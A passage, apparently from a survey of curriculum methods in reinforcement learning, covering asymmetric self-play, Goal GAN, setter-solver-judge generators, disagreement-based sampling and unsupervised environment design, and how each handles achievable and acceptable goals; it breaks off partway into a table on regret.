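Under the first two rules, an invalid goal earns Alice 0 however hard it would have been for Bob, so she has nothing to gain from one. The third rule only penalizes a goal outside the placement area, and the reward for such a goal can sometimes exceed the penalty. Plappert and colleagues do not discuss this difference, but it follows from their payoffs.

Let p be the probability that Bob fails at a goal inside the area, and q the probability that he fails at one outside it. In a single turn, Alice's expected reward is

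- inside: 1 + 5p
- outside: −2 + 5q

The second is larger when 5q − 5p > 3, or when q exceeds p by more than 0.6. Training then pushes Alice towards the goals the penalty was supposed to discourage. The failure rates below are invented to illustrate how this could happen.

| Stage of training | p | q | Inside | Outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob can do nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
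| Bob is improving | 0.5 | 0.95 | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| Bob has nearly mastered the area | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The penalty always works while Bob fails at 40 per cent or more of the permitted goals, since q cannot be greater than 1. It can stop working once he fails less often than that. Bob practises mostly inside the area, so p falls steadily. Outside it, he improves only as far as his skills carry over, and some goals, such as a block that Alice slid beyond the gripper's reach, may stay hard whatever he has learned. The gap between q and p therefore tends to widen during training. If Alice moves outside, Bob starts to practise there, q falls, and her advantage from setting goals there may disappear again.

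The penalty is even weaker over a full episode. Once Bob fails, the program skips his remaining turns and counts them as failures, so an early failure also raises Alice's reward for every later goal. Suppose p = 0.1, Alice is choosing the first of five goals, and she can keep all her later goals inside the area. Ignoring the discounting of later rewards, she gains by setting this first goal outside the area once q exceeds p by about 0.15. After Bob has failed, the incentive reverses, because every later goal counts as a failure and Alice gets 6 for a goal inside the area but only 3 for one outside.

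Plappert and colleagues do not report how often Alice chose penalised goals, so it is unclear whether any of this happened. A designer could rule it out in the single-turn case by raising the penalty to 5, the amount that Alice earns from a failure. Withholding the 5 points from any goal outside the area would be simpler.

Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, do the latter. Their Alice and Bob move a 5-centimetre cube on a table, where the permitted workspace measures 35 × 35 × 35 centimetres. Alice earns 1 point if the cube ends inside the workspace in a new position, and only then can she earn 5 more if Bob fails, so a goal outside the workspace earns her nothing even if Bob fails at it. They are also more open about the purpose of such a rule, describing the penalty as something designers can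 craft by hand "to introduce a prior".

### What Bob learned at OpenAI

Plappert and colleagues trained Bob only on Alice's goals and tested it on four kinds of task that they had designed by hand: pushing a block, flipping it, holding it in the air and stacking two blocks. With one or two blocks on the table, Bob quickly learned to solve all four.

The hand-designed alternatives had what looks like an advantage, because they trained on those same four kinds of task. In the basic mix, half the goals were pushing and flipping, 35 per cent were holding a block in the air and 15 per cent were stacking. Three curricula then tried to make this mix learnable:

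| Curriculum | How it made goals easier at first | What the solver learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | Targets close to the blocks, with loose matching of rotation | Pushing and flipping a single block |
| Distribution | Few goals in the air or in stacks, with more added later | Nothing |
| Full | Both of the above | Neither picking up nor stacking |

Each curriculum became harder automatically as the solver improved. Plappert and colleagues say they spent a good deal of time on these baselines but could not make them competitive.

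It is tempting to conclude that Alice chooses better goals than people do. But Alice supplies more than goals. Each time Bob fails, the program takes the sequence of actions that Alice used, labels it with the goal she reached, and trains Bob to imitate it. Plappert and colleagues call this Alice behavioural cloning. Bob's training minimises

L = L_RL + 0.5 L_abc,

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and L_abc is small when Bob would probably have chosen Alice's actions. The program skips the goals that Bob achieved, because Alice may have reached them by accident or in a roundabout way, and imitating her could make him worse.

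When the researchers turned cloning off, Bob failed at every held-out task, so the goals alone were not enough, at least in this system. The comparison shows that self-play with cloning beats hand-designed curricula without it. Because nobody tested those curricula with demonstrations, it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from Alice's choice of goals.

Nevertheless, the team had not listed some of those goals. Besides lifting several blocks at once, Alice built a tower and kept it balanced with a joint of the arm. Plappert and colleagues thought that Bob would have had trouble finding this trick on his own, but with cloning he eventually learned it. A designer would probably not have included such a goal in a grammar, though the skill may not be useful.

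In a larger experiment with up to ten varied objects, Bob could also do many tasks with objects he had never seen, such as setting a table or standing dominoes in a curve. He was weaker at capturing rolling balls, fitting arched pieces together into a rainbow, and stacking more than three blocks.

### Results with a fixed workspace

Jansonnie and colleagues used self-play differently. After training Bob on Alice's goals, they kept his basic movement skills and trained a new controller to combine them for each of six test tasks. Each task involves moving an object to a target but differs in some way from Bob's original training. The table gives the success rates in simulation. "Self-play alone" is Bob with no further training, and "from scratch" is the better of two policies that learned each task without self-play, using hindsight experience replay.

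| Task | Self-play skills with a new controller | Self-play alone | From scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger workspace | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Target in the air | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gripper locked shut | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Sphere instead of a cube | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Wall in the way | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target inside a box | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

Bob could also succeed outside the workspace to which the rule limited training goals. In the first test, which used a volume of 45 × 45 × 40 centimetres, nearly twice that of the training workspace, Bob succeeded 94 per cent of the time without further training. This suggests that restricting training goals need not restrict the solver's abilities as tightly, at least for positions just beyond the boundary.

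Bob alone never got past the wall and seldom reached the inside of the box, because Alice's environment had contained neither obstacle. With the gripper locked, even the new controller did much worse than a policy trained from scratch. Jansonnie and colleagues explain that the skills favour grasping, which is impossible when the gripper can't open. The goals Alice sets depend on the room and body the designers give her, and this can narrow Bob's skills as much as any rule about which goals are allowed.

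The researchers then ran two of the controllers on a real arm. The success rate in the larger workspace was again 0.83, over 103 trials. With the wall, it was 0.59 over 36 trials, and many of the failures were collisions.

### What Alice's success guarantees

A goal is achievable if at least one policy can reach it from s₀, so any state Alice reaches from s₀ is achievable. If a stack looks stable but always topples, the standing stack can't become a goal, because Alice will never manage to leave it standing. Designers therefore need no extra work to secure the achievability part of precision, even when nobody could have written down why a goal is impossible.

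The guarantee holds only if Bob starts from the same state as Alice, which is why the repeat version has to reset the environment, and it does not apply to the reverse version. It is also based on a single success, which may have been luck. If a block that Alice dropped happened to bounce into place, Bob may never learn to do the same reliably and has little to gain from copying her.

A goal that Alice has reached may still not be useful. Her turn ends after a fixed number of steps, so a block could still be falling at that moment, and the program would make that state the goal. More generally, Racanière and colleagues object that self-play helps only if the tasks people want are close to those Alice produces, and that guaranteeing this is probably as hard as the original learning problem.

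In a maze experiment by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, all the self-play goals were achievable, but whether they helped depended on how often self-play began with the light off. The target task always began with the light off, and the agent had to turn it on to see the key and the door. When self-play began with the light off only 30 per cent of the time, reverse self-play worked well because Alice tended to turn the light off and Bob had to turn it back on. Repeat self-play did poorly because Bob usually started with the light on and got little practice at finding the switch. When the light was off half the time, the agent learned quickly with repeat self-play.

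Acceptability is also left to the designers. OpenAI's second check stops a state with a block on the floor from becoming a goal, but it covers only Alice's final state, so it cannot prevent the fall, which is harmless in a simulator but might not be elsewhere. It doesn't cover how Bob reaches the goal either. Jansonnie and colleagues found that their trained policies tended to press the gripper into the table, and they had to limit how low it could go before they could safely run the policies on the real arm. They attributed the collisions with the wall to a reward that "only encourages success without safety considerations".

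A rule can apply to behaviour instead of goals. In *Learning Goal Embeddings via Self-Play for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Sukhbaatar, Denton and colleagues, 2018), a simulated four-legged robot lost 10 points and the episode ended if it jumped too high, during both self-play and the final task. This penalty discouraged a dangerous route even when the destination was acceptable, but it also made exploration harder.

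### Why Alice's goals can be narrow

Asymmetric self-play does not directly reward Alice for setting varied goals. Reinforcement learning maximises her average reward, and she can achieve that by finding one thing Bob is bad at and repeating it until he improves. Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 paper that Alice's objective leads her to seek only "the single hardest thing for Bob". In their experiment with the swimming worm, she came to favour one direction, so she was mostly teaching Bob to swim that way. They suggest training several Alices and forcing them to differ.

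Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) found a more serious case in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*. The task was to move a point to one fixed place in a maze from anywhere else, so their Alice set starting positions instead of goals by moving away from the target, and Bob had to get back. Bob learned faster than a policy that started from random positions, but then stopped improving and still failed from more than 40 per cent of starting positions.

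They give two reasons. Alice drew her movements from a single bell curve, which can be centred on only one direction at a time, so she tended to settle on one. Her reward could also vanish. If Bob improves faster than Alice and can return from everywhere she goes more quickly than she got there, then t_B < t_A and she receives 0 whatever she does. With no difference between good and bad choices, she has nothing to learn from. (OpenAI's reward has the same weakness, since Alice gets 1 point for every permitted goal if Bob solves them all.)

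To illustrate this, Florensa and colleagues built an artificial Bob who could return from any point within a certain radius of the target, but from none beyond it. Within ten rounds of training, Alice had settled on one small patch just outside the circle, although any other point just outside it would have worked equally well. When they then enlarged the circle to cover that patch, her reward dropped to 0, but she stayed there.

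Sukhbaatar and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism in a footnote. They argue that an analysis by the same group, which had suggested that self-play was inherently unstable, relied on a sudden jump in Bob's ability relative to Alice's, and that such a jump is unlikely in practice. This is a fair point about the artificial Bob, whose skill the experimenters changed. It does not explain the maze result, where Bob was learning in the ordinary way, or the worm's preferred direction, which did not require a jump.

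The problem seems to depend on how Alice is built. In the 2018 work with the four-legged robot, Sukhbaatar and colleagues added a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied her actions are. By the end of training her goals lay in every direction, and they report that a large bonus was important for this. But all those goals were close to the start, because Alice had only 50 steps to reach each one. Plappert and colleagues also used a small entropy bonus, let Alice choose among 11 separate values for each component of a movement instead of using a bell curve, and had both policies play against older versions of their opponents in 20 per cent of games. Bob's success on the held-out tasks is indirect evidence that Alice's goals were fairly varied, although the paper shows examples of them and does not measure how much of the goal space they covered.

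Breadth also takes training time. When Florensa and colleagues compared methods for teaching a four-legged robot to walk to any point, self-play did better than random goals but worse than their own generator, which proposes coordinates of intermediate difficulty without having to walk there. They add that the comparison favours self-play because it leaves out the attempts needed to train Alice, which were as many as Bob's. Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022) raise a similar problem in *It Takes Four to Tango*. Alice can set only goals she has learned to reach, so early in training she may waste many episodes on simple and repetitive ones. They have separate generators choose the goals instead, which means giving up Alice's demonstration.

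Later systems have often made the same trade-off. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) applies OpenAI's scheme to a language model that writes questions for another to answer, and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) traces this family of methods back to Sukhbaatar and colleagues. Writing a question doesn't show that anyone can answer it, although some language-model systems require the generator to carry out its own task first.

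In robotics, Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, use a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) as Alice. Bob is a system that writes and revises a robot's control program. When Alice acts as an adversary, she reads the program, looks for a weakness and changes the scene to expose it, for instance by moving an object while the robot is working. She no longer performs the task herself, so nothing guarantees that Bob can succeed in the new scene. Instead, her score for a change is

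U = (1 − s₀) · max(0, s_end − s₀),

where s₀ (a success rate here, not a state) is how often the program succeeds in the changed scene at first, and s_end is how often it succeeds two rounds of revision later. An impossible scene has s₀ = s_end = 0 and earns nothing. One that the program always fails at first and later handles 80 per cent of the time earns 0.8.

With this Alice, three existing systems improved by about 14 to 20 percentage points on changed scenes not used in the revisions. But her designers have gone back to restricting the space in advance. Alice is free to look for Bob's weaknesses, but she can make only the kinds of change the designers have supplied tools for, within ranges they set, and the task's success test stays the same.

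## Training a generator to propose achievable goals

Alice has to reach every goal she sets, which proves that the goal is achievable but takes a whole turn of acting each time. A generator that outputs coordinates is much faster, but its proposals aren't guaranteed to be achievable. It has to learn the boundary of the achievable goals from the solver's attempts, unless the designers can describe that boundary and build it into the goal space.

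Because a success proves more than a failure does, most of the methods below start from goals the solver has reached and work outwards.

### Goal GAN

Florensa and colleagues released an early method of this kind, Goal GAN, in 2017. It adapts generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces examples and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Each round goes as follows:

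1. The generator G turns random numbers z into goals. These make up two thirds of the round's goals, and the rest come from a list of earlier ones, so that the solver doesn't forget them.
2. The solver trains on the goals.
3. The program works out the solver's success rate on each goal g. It sets a label y to 1 if the rate is between 0.1 and 0.9, and to 0 otherwise.
4. The discriminator D learns to recognise goals labelled 1, and G learns to produce goals that D can't tell from them.

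In the last step, D minimises

E[ y (D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)(D(g) + 1)² ] + E[ (D(G(z)) + 1)² ]

and G minimises

E[ D(G(z))² ],

where E means an average. Training moves D's output towards 1 for goals of the right difficulty, and towards −1 for goals that were too easy or too hard and for everything G has just produced. G aims for an output of 0, halfway between. The term with (1 − y) is Florensa and colleagues' addition. It lets the networks learn from bad examples as well as good ones, which helps when good ones are scarce.

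These formulas have no term for achievability, but any goal that the solver reaches at least a tenth of the time must be achievable. A generator that keeps to such goals therefore proposes only achievable ones, without needing a description of which goals are achievable. The exact cut-offs hardly matter, since Florensa and colleagues got much the same results with any lower limit under 0.25 and any upper limit above 0.75.

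A random generator would mostly propose goals that an untrained solver never reaches, so nearly every label would be 0. Florensa and colleagues therefore began by running the untrained solver, recording the states it visited, and training G to imitate them.

In tests with a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, about 20 per cent of the training goals were at the right difficulty at any time. Many of the others were achievable goals that the solver had already mastered, so this figure doesn't measure the method's precision. Even so, the robot learned almost as fast as with a method that needs far more resources, which draws positions from the reachable part of the maze and keeps only those with the right success rate. The robot learned more slowly when G imitated every goal from the previous round regardless of its label.

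### A shrinking share of achievable goals

Florensa and colleagues tested what happens when achievable goals become rare by adding dimensions to their toy world, in which a point can reach only 20 per cent of a square. Each dimension runs from −5 to 5, but each new one confines the point to between −0.3 and 0.3, which is 6 per cent of the range, so the achievable share falls to 1.2 per cent in three dimensions and 0.07 per cent in four. For six dimensions Florensa and colleagues give a share of 0.00023, or about 1 in 4,300. (Counting only points inside the region gives a much smaller figure, about 2.6 in a million. Theirs seems to include goals just outside it that the success test would still accept.)

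Averaged over five runs, Goal GAN's results after 200 rounds fell less in the higher dimensions than those of uniform sampling. The version that ignored the labels also did worse there, because nothing kept its goals within the narrow region.

A solver that sampled goals uniformly but was rewarded for getting closer to them scored perfectly. The best policy in this world is to move in a straight line, so a reward based on distance is ideal and the choice of goals hardly matters. The same reward failed with the four-legged robot, which learned to stand still. The test is good evidence that a generator can find a small achievable region, but it used about the easiest possible solver, a point moving in straight lines.

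### Setter, solver and judge

Racanière and colleagues separate what Goal GAN combines in one label. Their system has a solver, a generator (which they call the setter) and a judge that predicts whether the solver will succeed.

The generator S takes a random vector z and a desired success probability f, and outputs a goal g = S(z, f). Setting f to 0.25, for example, requests a goal that the solver should reach a quarter of the time. S is also invertible, so S⁻¹(g, f) gives the z that would have produced g. The generator is more likely to propose g if this z is a typical draw from the normal distribution that supplies the random vectors than if it is an extreme value.

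The judge J outputs a number for each goal, and σ(J(g)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−J(g))) is its estimate of the solver's chance of success. It learns from the result R of each attempt, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, by minimising

L_judge = −E[ R log σ(J(g)) + (1 − R) log(1 − σ(J(g))) ].

This loss is small when the judge gives high probabilities to goals the solver then reaches and low probabilities to goals it fails to reach. The judge can be trained on a single attempt at each goal, whereas Goal GAN needs several attempts to estimate a success rate.

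The generator minimises the sum of three losses.

The **validity** loss is L_val = E[ −log p(S⁻¹(g + ξ, f)) ]. The average is over goals g that the solver has achieved, with a little random noise ξ added, and p is the probability of drawing the z that S⁻¹ returns. Minimising this loss makes the generator more likely to propose goals like those the solver has achieved, including those it achieved by accident. If the arm is trying to put red on blue and leaves red beside blue instead, "red beside blue" becomes an example of an achievable goal.

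The feasibility loss, L_feas = E[ (J(S(z, f)) − σ⁻¹(f))² ], is small when the judge's estimate matches the requested difficulty. For a request of f = 0.25, σ⁻¹(f) is about −1.1. If the judge estimates a 50 per cent chance of success on the proposed goal, J is 0 and the loss is about 1.2, so training moves the generator towards harder goals.

The **coverage** loss is L_cov = E[ log p(S(z, f)) ], where p is the probability density that the generator gives to its own proposals. The loss is high if the generator keeps proposing the same few goals and low if it spreads them out.

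Only the validity loss directly favours achievable goals. The coverage loss on its own would spread proposals evenly over all the goals the generator can express, most of which may be impossible. The feasibility loss doesn't exclude impossible goals either, because a goal with a success probability of exactly 0 almost perfectly meets a request for a probability near 0.

The validity loss has to use goals already achieved, because only those are known to be achievable. No list of impossible goals exists, and one can't be compiled from the solver's failures. The tower of four contributes nothing to this loss until the solver has built one. Racanière and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may not cover all achievable goals, but call it a good estimate when there is no other source of knowledge.

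The generator can still propose goals the solver hasn't reached before, because the coverage loss spreads its proposals a little further than the examples. If the solver reaches some of these new goals, they become examples too. Racanière and colleagues show this in a simple task where the solver must go to given coordinates in an L-shaped room. The designers supplied only a rough rectangle containing the room. At first the generator proposed points outside the room. The validity loss then moved its proposals inside, and they gradually spread to fill the room as the solver improved.

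### Which losses are needed

Racanière and colleagues tested the losses on three harder tasks, with three runs for each combination.

In colour-finding, the solver moves around a simulated room full of furniture and coloured objects. Its goal is a colour, and it succeeds if the average colour of a small patch in the middle of its view is close to the goal. Sometimes the colour isn't in the room and the solver has to make it, for example by carrying a yellow object to a blue one and looking at the gap between them to get green. In the colour-pair version, two neighbouring patches must match two colours at once, which is much harder. Ignoring edge effects, a given view matches about 1 in 240 randomly chosen colours but only about 1 in 57,000 random pairs.

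In grid-world alchemy, the solver walks on a small grid containing four two-coloured objects. It picks up an object by walking over it and can't put it down. When it picks up a second object, the two merge into a new one. The goal is to produce a particular object. The colours change every episode, and so does the set of achievable goals.

| Task | Losses needed for good results |
| --- | --- |
| One colour | Various subsets of the three |
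| Colour pair | All three; removing any one made results much worse |
| Alchemy | Validity and coverage; feasibility only made results more consistent |

Alchemy doesn't need the feasibility loss, probably because an unskilled solver already has some chance of success there. Racanière and colleagues note that even the hardest alchemy tasks are somewhat feasible early in training, whereas random behaviour rarely achieves a pair of bright colours. Each condition had only three runs, but the result for colour pairs is convincing because the drop was large. The claim about consistency in alchemy is weaker because it concerns differences between those few runs.

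Alchemy also needed a handwritten rule, because the generator could otherwise settle on trivial goals that the solver met without picking anything up. Such goals are achievable, so a method that learns achievability would not reject them. Racanière and colleagues withheld the reward in these cases and excluded them from the validity loss, much like OpenAI's rule that at least one block must have moved.

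When the achievable goals change every episode, the generator has to infer from an image which goals are possible. Giving the generator and the judge a view of the room improved results in alchemy and in the repainted version of colour-finding. In alchemy, the solver did nearly as well as one trained on goals drawn from the true set of possible tasks. But with more objects and colours, even a generator with this view did not reliably produce feasible goals. In the repainted room, the generator did better when the image was shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, which leaves little but the room's main colours. This worked because the researchers already knew that those colours determined which goals were possible.

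Racanière and colleagues then compared their method with their own version of Goal GAN, using the same solver. The two did about equally well on the task of going to a location, but Goal GAN did worse on both colour tasks, where it tended to choose goals that were too easy. The researchers suggest that its discriminator used most of its capacity to tell possible goals from impossible ones, leaving little for judging difficulty. The comparison seems reasonably fair, because they tuned Goal GAN's settings and gave it a simpler network when the one from their own method made it unstable. However, they also changed it to train continuously instead of in rounds, so these are not quite the results of the original algorithm.

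### Steering towards desired goals

A goal can be achievable and at the right difficulty and still be useless. Racanière and colleagues address this with an optional fourth loss. The designers supply a sample of goals that they want the solver to learn, and another discriminator, D, compares these with the generator's proposals. D minimises

L_disc = E_desired[ D(g) ] − E[ D(S(z, f)) ],

so it learns to give low scores to desired goals and high scores to the generator's. The generator adds

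L_des = β · E[ D(S(z, f)) ]

to its own losses and so learns to propose goals with low scores. The weight β sets how much this matters compared with validity, feasibility and coverage. This kind of discriminator can show the generator which way to move even when none of its current goals resemble the desired ones. That is the usual situation at the start, when it can only usefully propose easy goals.

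In the colour-pair task, the desired goals were pairs drawn from 12 bright colours: the three primary colours, the three secondary colours and a slightly muted version of each. A solver trained only on these pairs learned nothing, because it almost never reached one by chance. A solver trained with the ordinary generator eventually learned them, but one trained with the desirability loss learned them much sooner, kept an advantage and did no worse on random colour pairs.

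In alchemy, the desired goals were the hardest ones, which required combining half the objects in the room. This time, the solver that trained directly on the desired goals started learning first. Those goals were somewhat feasible from the beginning and always possible in the room where they were set, whereas the generator had to learn which goals were possible in each room. Once it had, the solver with the steered generator overtook the other and mastered the tasks sooner. The steered generator's advantage over the ordinary one was smaller than in the colour task. Steering therefore seems most useful when the desired goals are too hard to practise directly and the generator can already identify possible goals.

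The desirability loss is softer than a rule because it makes some goals more likely without forbidding any. On the block table, a designer could supply hundreds of tidy arrangements on the tabletop, and the generator would probably propose fewer blocks on the floor. But a floor goal might still satisfy the other losses, which favor goals that are varied, achievable and at the right difficulty. The generator can't rule out any goal in its output range, because an invertible network fed with bell-curve noise gives each one some probability, however small. That may not matter if the designer merely prefers some goals, but to exclude dangerous ones, the designer needs a filter or a restricted goal space.

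### Modelling the boundary separately

Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, model achievability and difficulty separately and multiply the results. One neural network, P(g), predicts the solver's chance of reaching g. Another model, V(g), is trained on every state the solver has reached and draws a boundary around them, leaving out a few outliers. The method aims to sample goals with probability

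p(g) ∝ exp( h(P(g)) ) · V(g),

where h is a hump-shaped curve that is highest at medium difficulty.

The generator here is not a network but a set of 100 candidate goals, called particles, which move through the goal space as the solver improves. Particle x_i moves in the direction

(1/n) Σ_j [ k(x_j, x_i) ∇ log p(x_j) + ∇ k(x_j, x_i) ],

where n is the number of particles, k is near 1 for particles close together and near 0 for distant ones, and both gradients ∇ are with respect to x_j. The first term moves particles towards goals with higher p, and the second pushes them apart so that they don't all gather in one place.

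Castanet and colleagues tested the method in mazes and with a simulated robot arm, using four runs per environment. Removing V made the results worse, probably because P has seen few attempts in unexplored regions and so may wrongly give an impossible goal a middling chance of success. Removing P instead also made the results worse, because the particles no longer tended to gather where the solver needed practice. In a further test, the particles moved towards places the solver had rarely reached, with nothing to exclude impossible goals. Most of them ended up on impossible goals, and the solver learned very inefficiently.

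The full method did best where walls break up the goal space, but in open spaces the methods did about equally well. In one task, the arm had to push a block through a maze on a table. The full method's average success rate over all achievable goals reached 0.8 within 10 million steps, while a rival method that picks goals from states the solver has rarely visited barely reached 0.5. Castanet and colleagues criticise the setter-solver method's invertible networks as too limited for environments with many walls, but they did not include that method in their comparison.

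V is stricter than the validity loss. It is zero outside the boundary, so no particle can settle there, and an achievable goal far from anything the solver has reached can't be chosen until the boundary expands. Proto-goal pruning has a similar limit, since it requires an event to have already happened. V can also become out of date, because it is trained on every state ever reached. If a wall is put across the table, the places it cuts off still count as valid. The solver still recovered when Castanet and colleagues added walls during training. Once the solver seems to have mastered everything, the particles spread over the whole region inside the boundary. The solver then tries the affected goals again and fails, which corrects P's estimates.

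### Using disagreement to find the frontier

Another approach is to choose goals whose outcome is uncertain. Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, separately train three networks to predict how well the solver will do on each goal, then sample goals in proportion to the standard deviation of the predictions.

The values below are invented, and treat each prediction as a probability of success.

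| Goal | Three predictions | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push a block a few centimetres | 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.008 |
| Stack two blocks | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.163 |
| Build a tower of four | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.008 |

The networks all predict that the first goal is easy and that the last is out of reach for now. Their predictions differ for stacking two blocks, which the solver sometimes manages, so the program chooses that goal 20 times as often as either of the others.

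Zhang and colleagues tested this method on 18 simulated robot and navigation tasks, and on most of them the solver learned faster than it did with the alternatives. The method also beat Goal GAN on the four-legged robot, even though they did not count the extra steps that Goal GAN uses to label goals. In a maze test, three networks worked as well as ten.

This method has no separate model of achievability, but after enough failures the networks all predict that an impossible goal will fail, so the program rarely chooses it. However, Zhang and colleagues draw candidates uniformly from the goal space, and disagreement only helps the program choose among the candidates drawn. If the achievable share were 0.00023, as in Florensa and colleagues' six-dimensional test, a batch of 1,000 candidates would contain an achievable goal only about a fifth of the time.

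Researchers still use both ideas. Salt and Gallagher (2025), in *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, fit a probability model to the states that follow each action and choose goals that are neither too likely nor too unlikely under it. Their tests are small. On the simplest, controlling a motor, uniform sampling also reached 90 per cent of the goals in its best run. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) keeps Goal GAN's preference for goals of intermediate difficulty but applies it to solvers that adapt over several episodes. It measures success only in the last few episodes, so that a goal doesn't count as hard just because the solver needed time to explore.

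In *Planning Goals for Exploration* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2023), an attempt at an impossible goal can be useful, whereas the methods above treat it as mostly wasted. The agent spends the first half of each episode heading for a goal and the second half exploring from wherever it ends up. It chooses the goal by simulating the first half in a learned model of the world and estimating how much it would discover from the final state. An unreachable point behind a wall may be a good choice if heading for it takes the agent into an unexplored corner. With this method, a simulated arm learned to stack three blocks. Low precision isn't necessarily a fault here, because the goal only serves to send the agent somewhere worth exploring. An impossible goal is harder to justify when the aim is to practise the goals themselves, as on OpenAI's block table.

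### Language goals that are mostly impossible

When goals are written in words, designers often can't list the impossible ones, and there may be no useful measure of distance between two goals. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, studied this in a text game called Little-Zoo. A goal is an instruction plus the objects in the room, which gives about 20 million combinations. Growing a lion requires feeding it a herbivore, growing the herbivore requires a plant, and growing the plant requires water, so "grow a lion" is impossible in a room without water. In the training set, 80 per cent of the goals were impossible, 16 per cent involved picking something up, 3.2 per cent growing a plant, 0.7 per cent growing a herbivore and 0.1 per cent growing a carnivore.

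The solver is a small language model, and a second copy of the same model learns to predict its chance of success, C(g), from recent attempts. MAGELLAN then estimates learning progress as the change in this prediction,

|C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|,

and mostly samples goals in proportion to it. Impossible goals get a value near 0, since the solver fails at them both times. So do mastered goals. The language model learns to represent related goals in similar ways, so an attempt at one also updates the prediction for others, including goals that the solver has never tried. On unseen goals, the average error in the predicted success rate was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

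With 25,000 goals and 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined groups to reach at least 90 per cent success in every category. A version with such groups learned faster because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group. When it explored, it picked one of five groups at random and then a goal from that group, so it drew a carnivore goal 1 time in 5, compared with 1 time in 1,000 for a uniform draw over all the goals. Gaven and colleagues add that this version would have failed completely if the experts had mixed possible and impossible goals in the same groups. The comparison shows how valuable it is when designers can describe the boundary between possible and impossible goals.

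After training, MAGELLAN represented most impossible goals close together and even grouped them by the reason they were impossible. But it also mistakenly placed a few carnivore goals among them, probably because the solver hadn't fully mastered that category. A goal that the solver has never achieved has a learning progress of 0, the same as a goal that nobody can achieve. The method can tell them apart only by trying them, so it keeps choosing 20 per cent of its goals at random even late in training.

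Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, look for evidence outside the solver's record. Before training, a language model reads descriptions of 256 goals in Craftax, a survival and crafting game. For each goal m, it lists a few other goals s that the solver should already be able to achieve before practising m is likely to help. The estimated readiness for m is

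r(m) = E₀(m) + Σ_s E(s, m) · P(s),

where P(s) is the solver's current success rate on s, E(s, m) is the weight that the language model gave it, and E₀(m) is the weight for starting without any preparation. The weights add up to 1. As the solver gets better at collecting 32 pieces of wood, for instance, its readiness to collect 64 rises, even if it has never done so. (Pappalardo and colleagues call this quantity feasibility, but it estimates whether practice will help, not whether the solver will succeed.)

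The complete method also uses the language model to predict which goals help with learning others. When the solver had one target to learn, the method did much better than learning progress alone. After about 1.5 billion steps, the success rate for reaching the dungeon was 44 per cent, against 2 per cent with learning progress alone, and for placing a furnace it was 79 per cent, against 0. Most of the improvement came from these predictions. Adding the readiness estimate sped up learning on three of the four targets but slowed it on the furnace, and it didn't consistently improve the final results.

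When all 256 goals counted equally, learning progress also did better than favouring goals of intermediate difficulty, with or without the language model. This suggests that Goal GAN's criterion may not be the best one even if a generator meets it perfectly, since a success rate of 50 per cent shows that a goal is achievable but not that the solver is improving at it.

### Acceptability

None of these methods can learn from the solver's record which goals are acceptable. If the arm succeeds half the time at putting a block in the far corner of the table and half the time at pushing one onto the floor, the two goals look the same in the record, however many attempts it contains.

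The methods may even favour the bad goal. Under the validity loss, each block that an untrained arm knocks onto the floor is an example of an achievable goal, so the generator becomes more likely to propose floor goals. Castanet and colleagues' boundary would expand to include the floor. MAGELLAN would select floor goals most often while the arm was getting better at pushing blocks there.

A preference has to come from people, whether as a rule, a sample of desired goals or the instructions to a language model. To apply a rule against floor goals to a learned generator, designers need to filter both its proposals and the examples of achieved goals it learns from. If they filter only the proposals, the generator keeps learning from every block that falls, and the filter may have to discard a large share of them. Racanière and colleagues similarly removed examples in alchemy when the solver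 hadn't picked anything up.

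## Stopping an adversary from setting impossible tasks

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced unsupervised environment design, in which a generator sets the whole environment, including the goal. Designers leave some parameters open, such as the positions of the walls, objects, starting point and target, and the generator fills them in. One complete setting is called a level. In the maze experiments, the generator placed the solver first, then the target, then one obstacle at a time.

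On the block table, such a generator could bolt a barrier to the tabletop or make the blocks heavier. It has much more freedom than Alice, who could only rearrange the blocks. But Alice had always reached the goals she set. When the generator proposes a new maze, nobody has solved it yet, and one badly placed wall can make the target unreachable.

The simplest option is domain randomisation, which draws the task's parameters at random. Dennis and colleagues point out that randomly scattered obstacles rarely form anything like a maze. Minimax training instead rewards the generator when the solver does badly, so the generator does best by walling in the target, and the solver learns nothing. The same thing happened with a simulated hopping robot whose joints the generator could push. For the first 300 rounds, the researchers limited how hard it could push. When they removed the limit, the generator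 made the task impossible, and the solver's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training.

### Regret

Dennis and colleagues instead reward the generator for the solver's regret, which is the best return any policy could achieve on a level minus the solver's return. The return is the total reward from one attempt. In the invented figures below, the best return is lower in the hard maze because a longer route earns less.

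| Maze | Best achievable return | Solver's return | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
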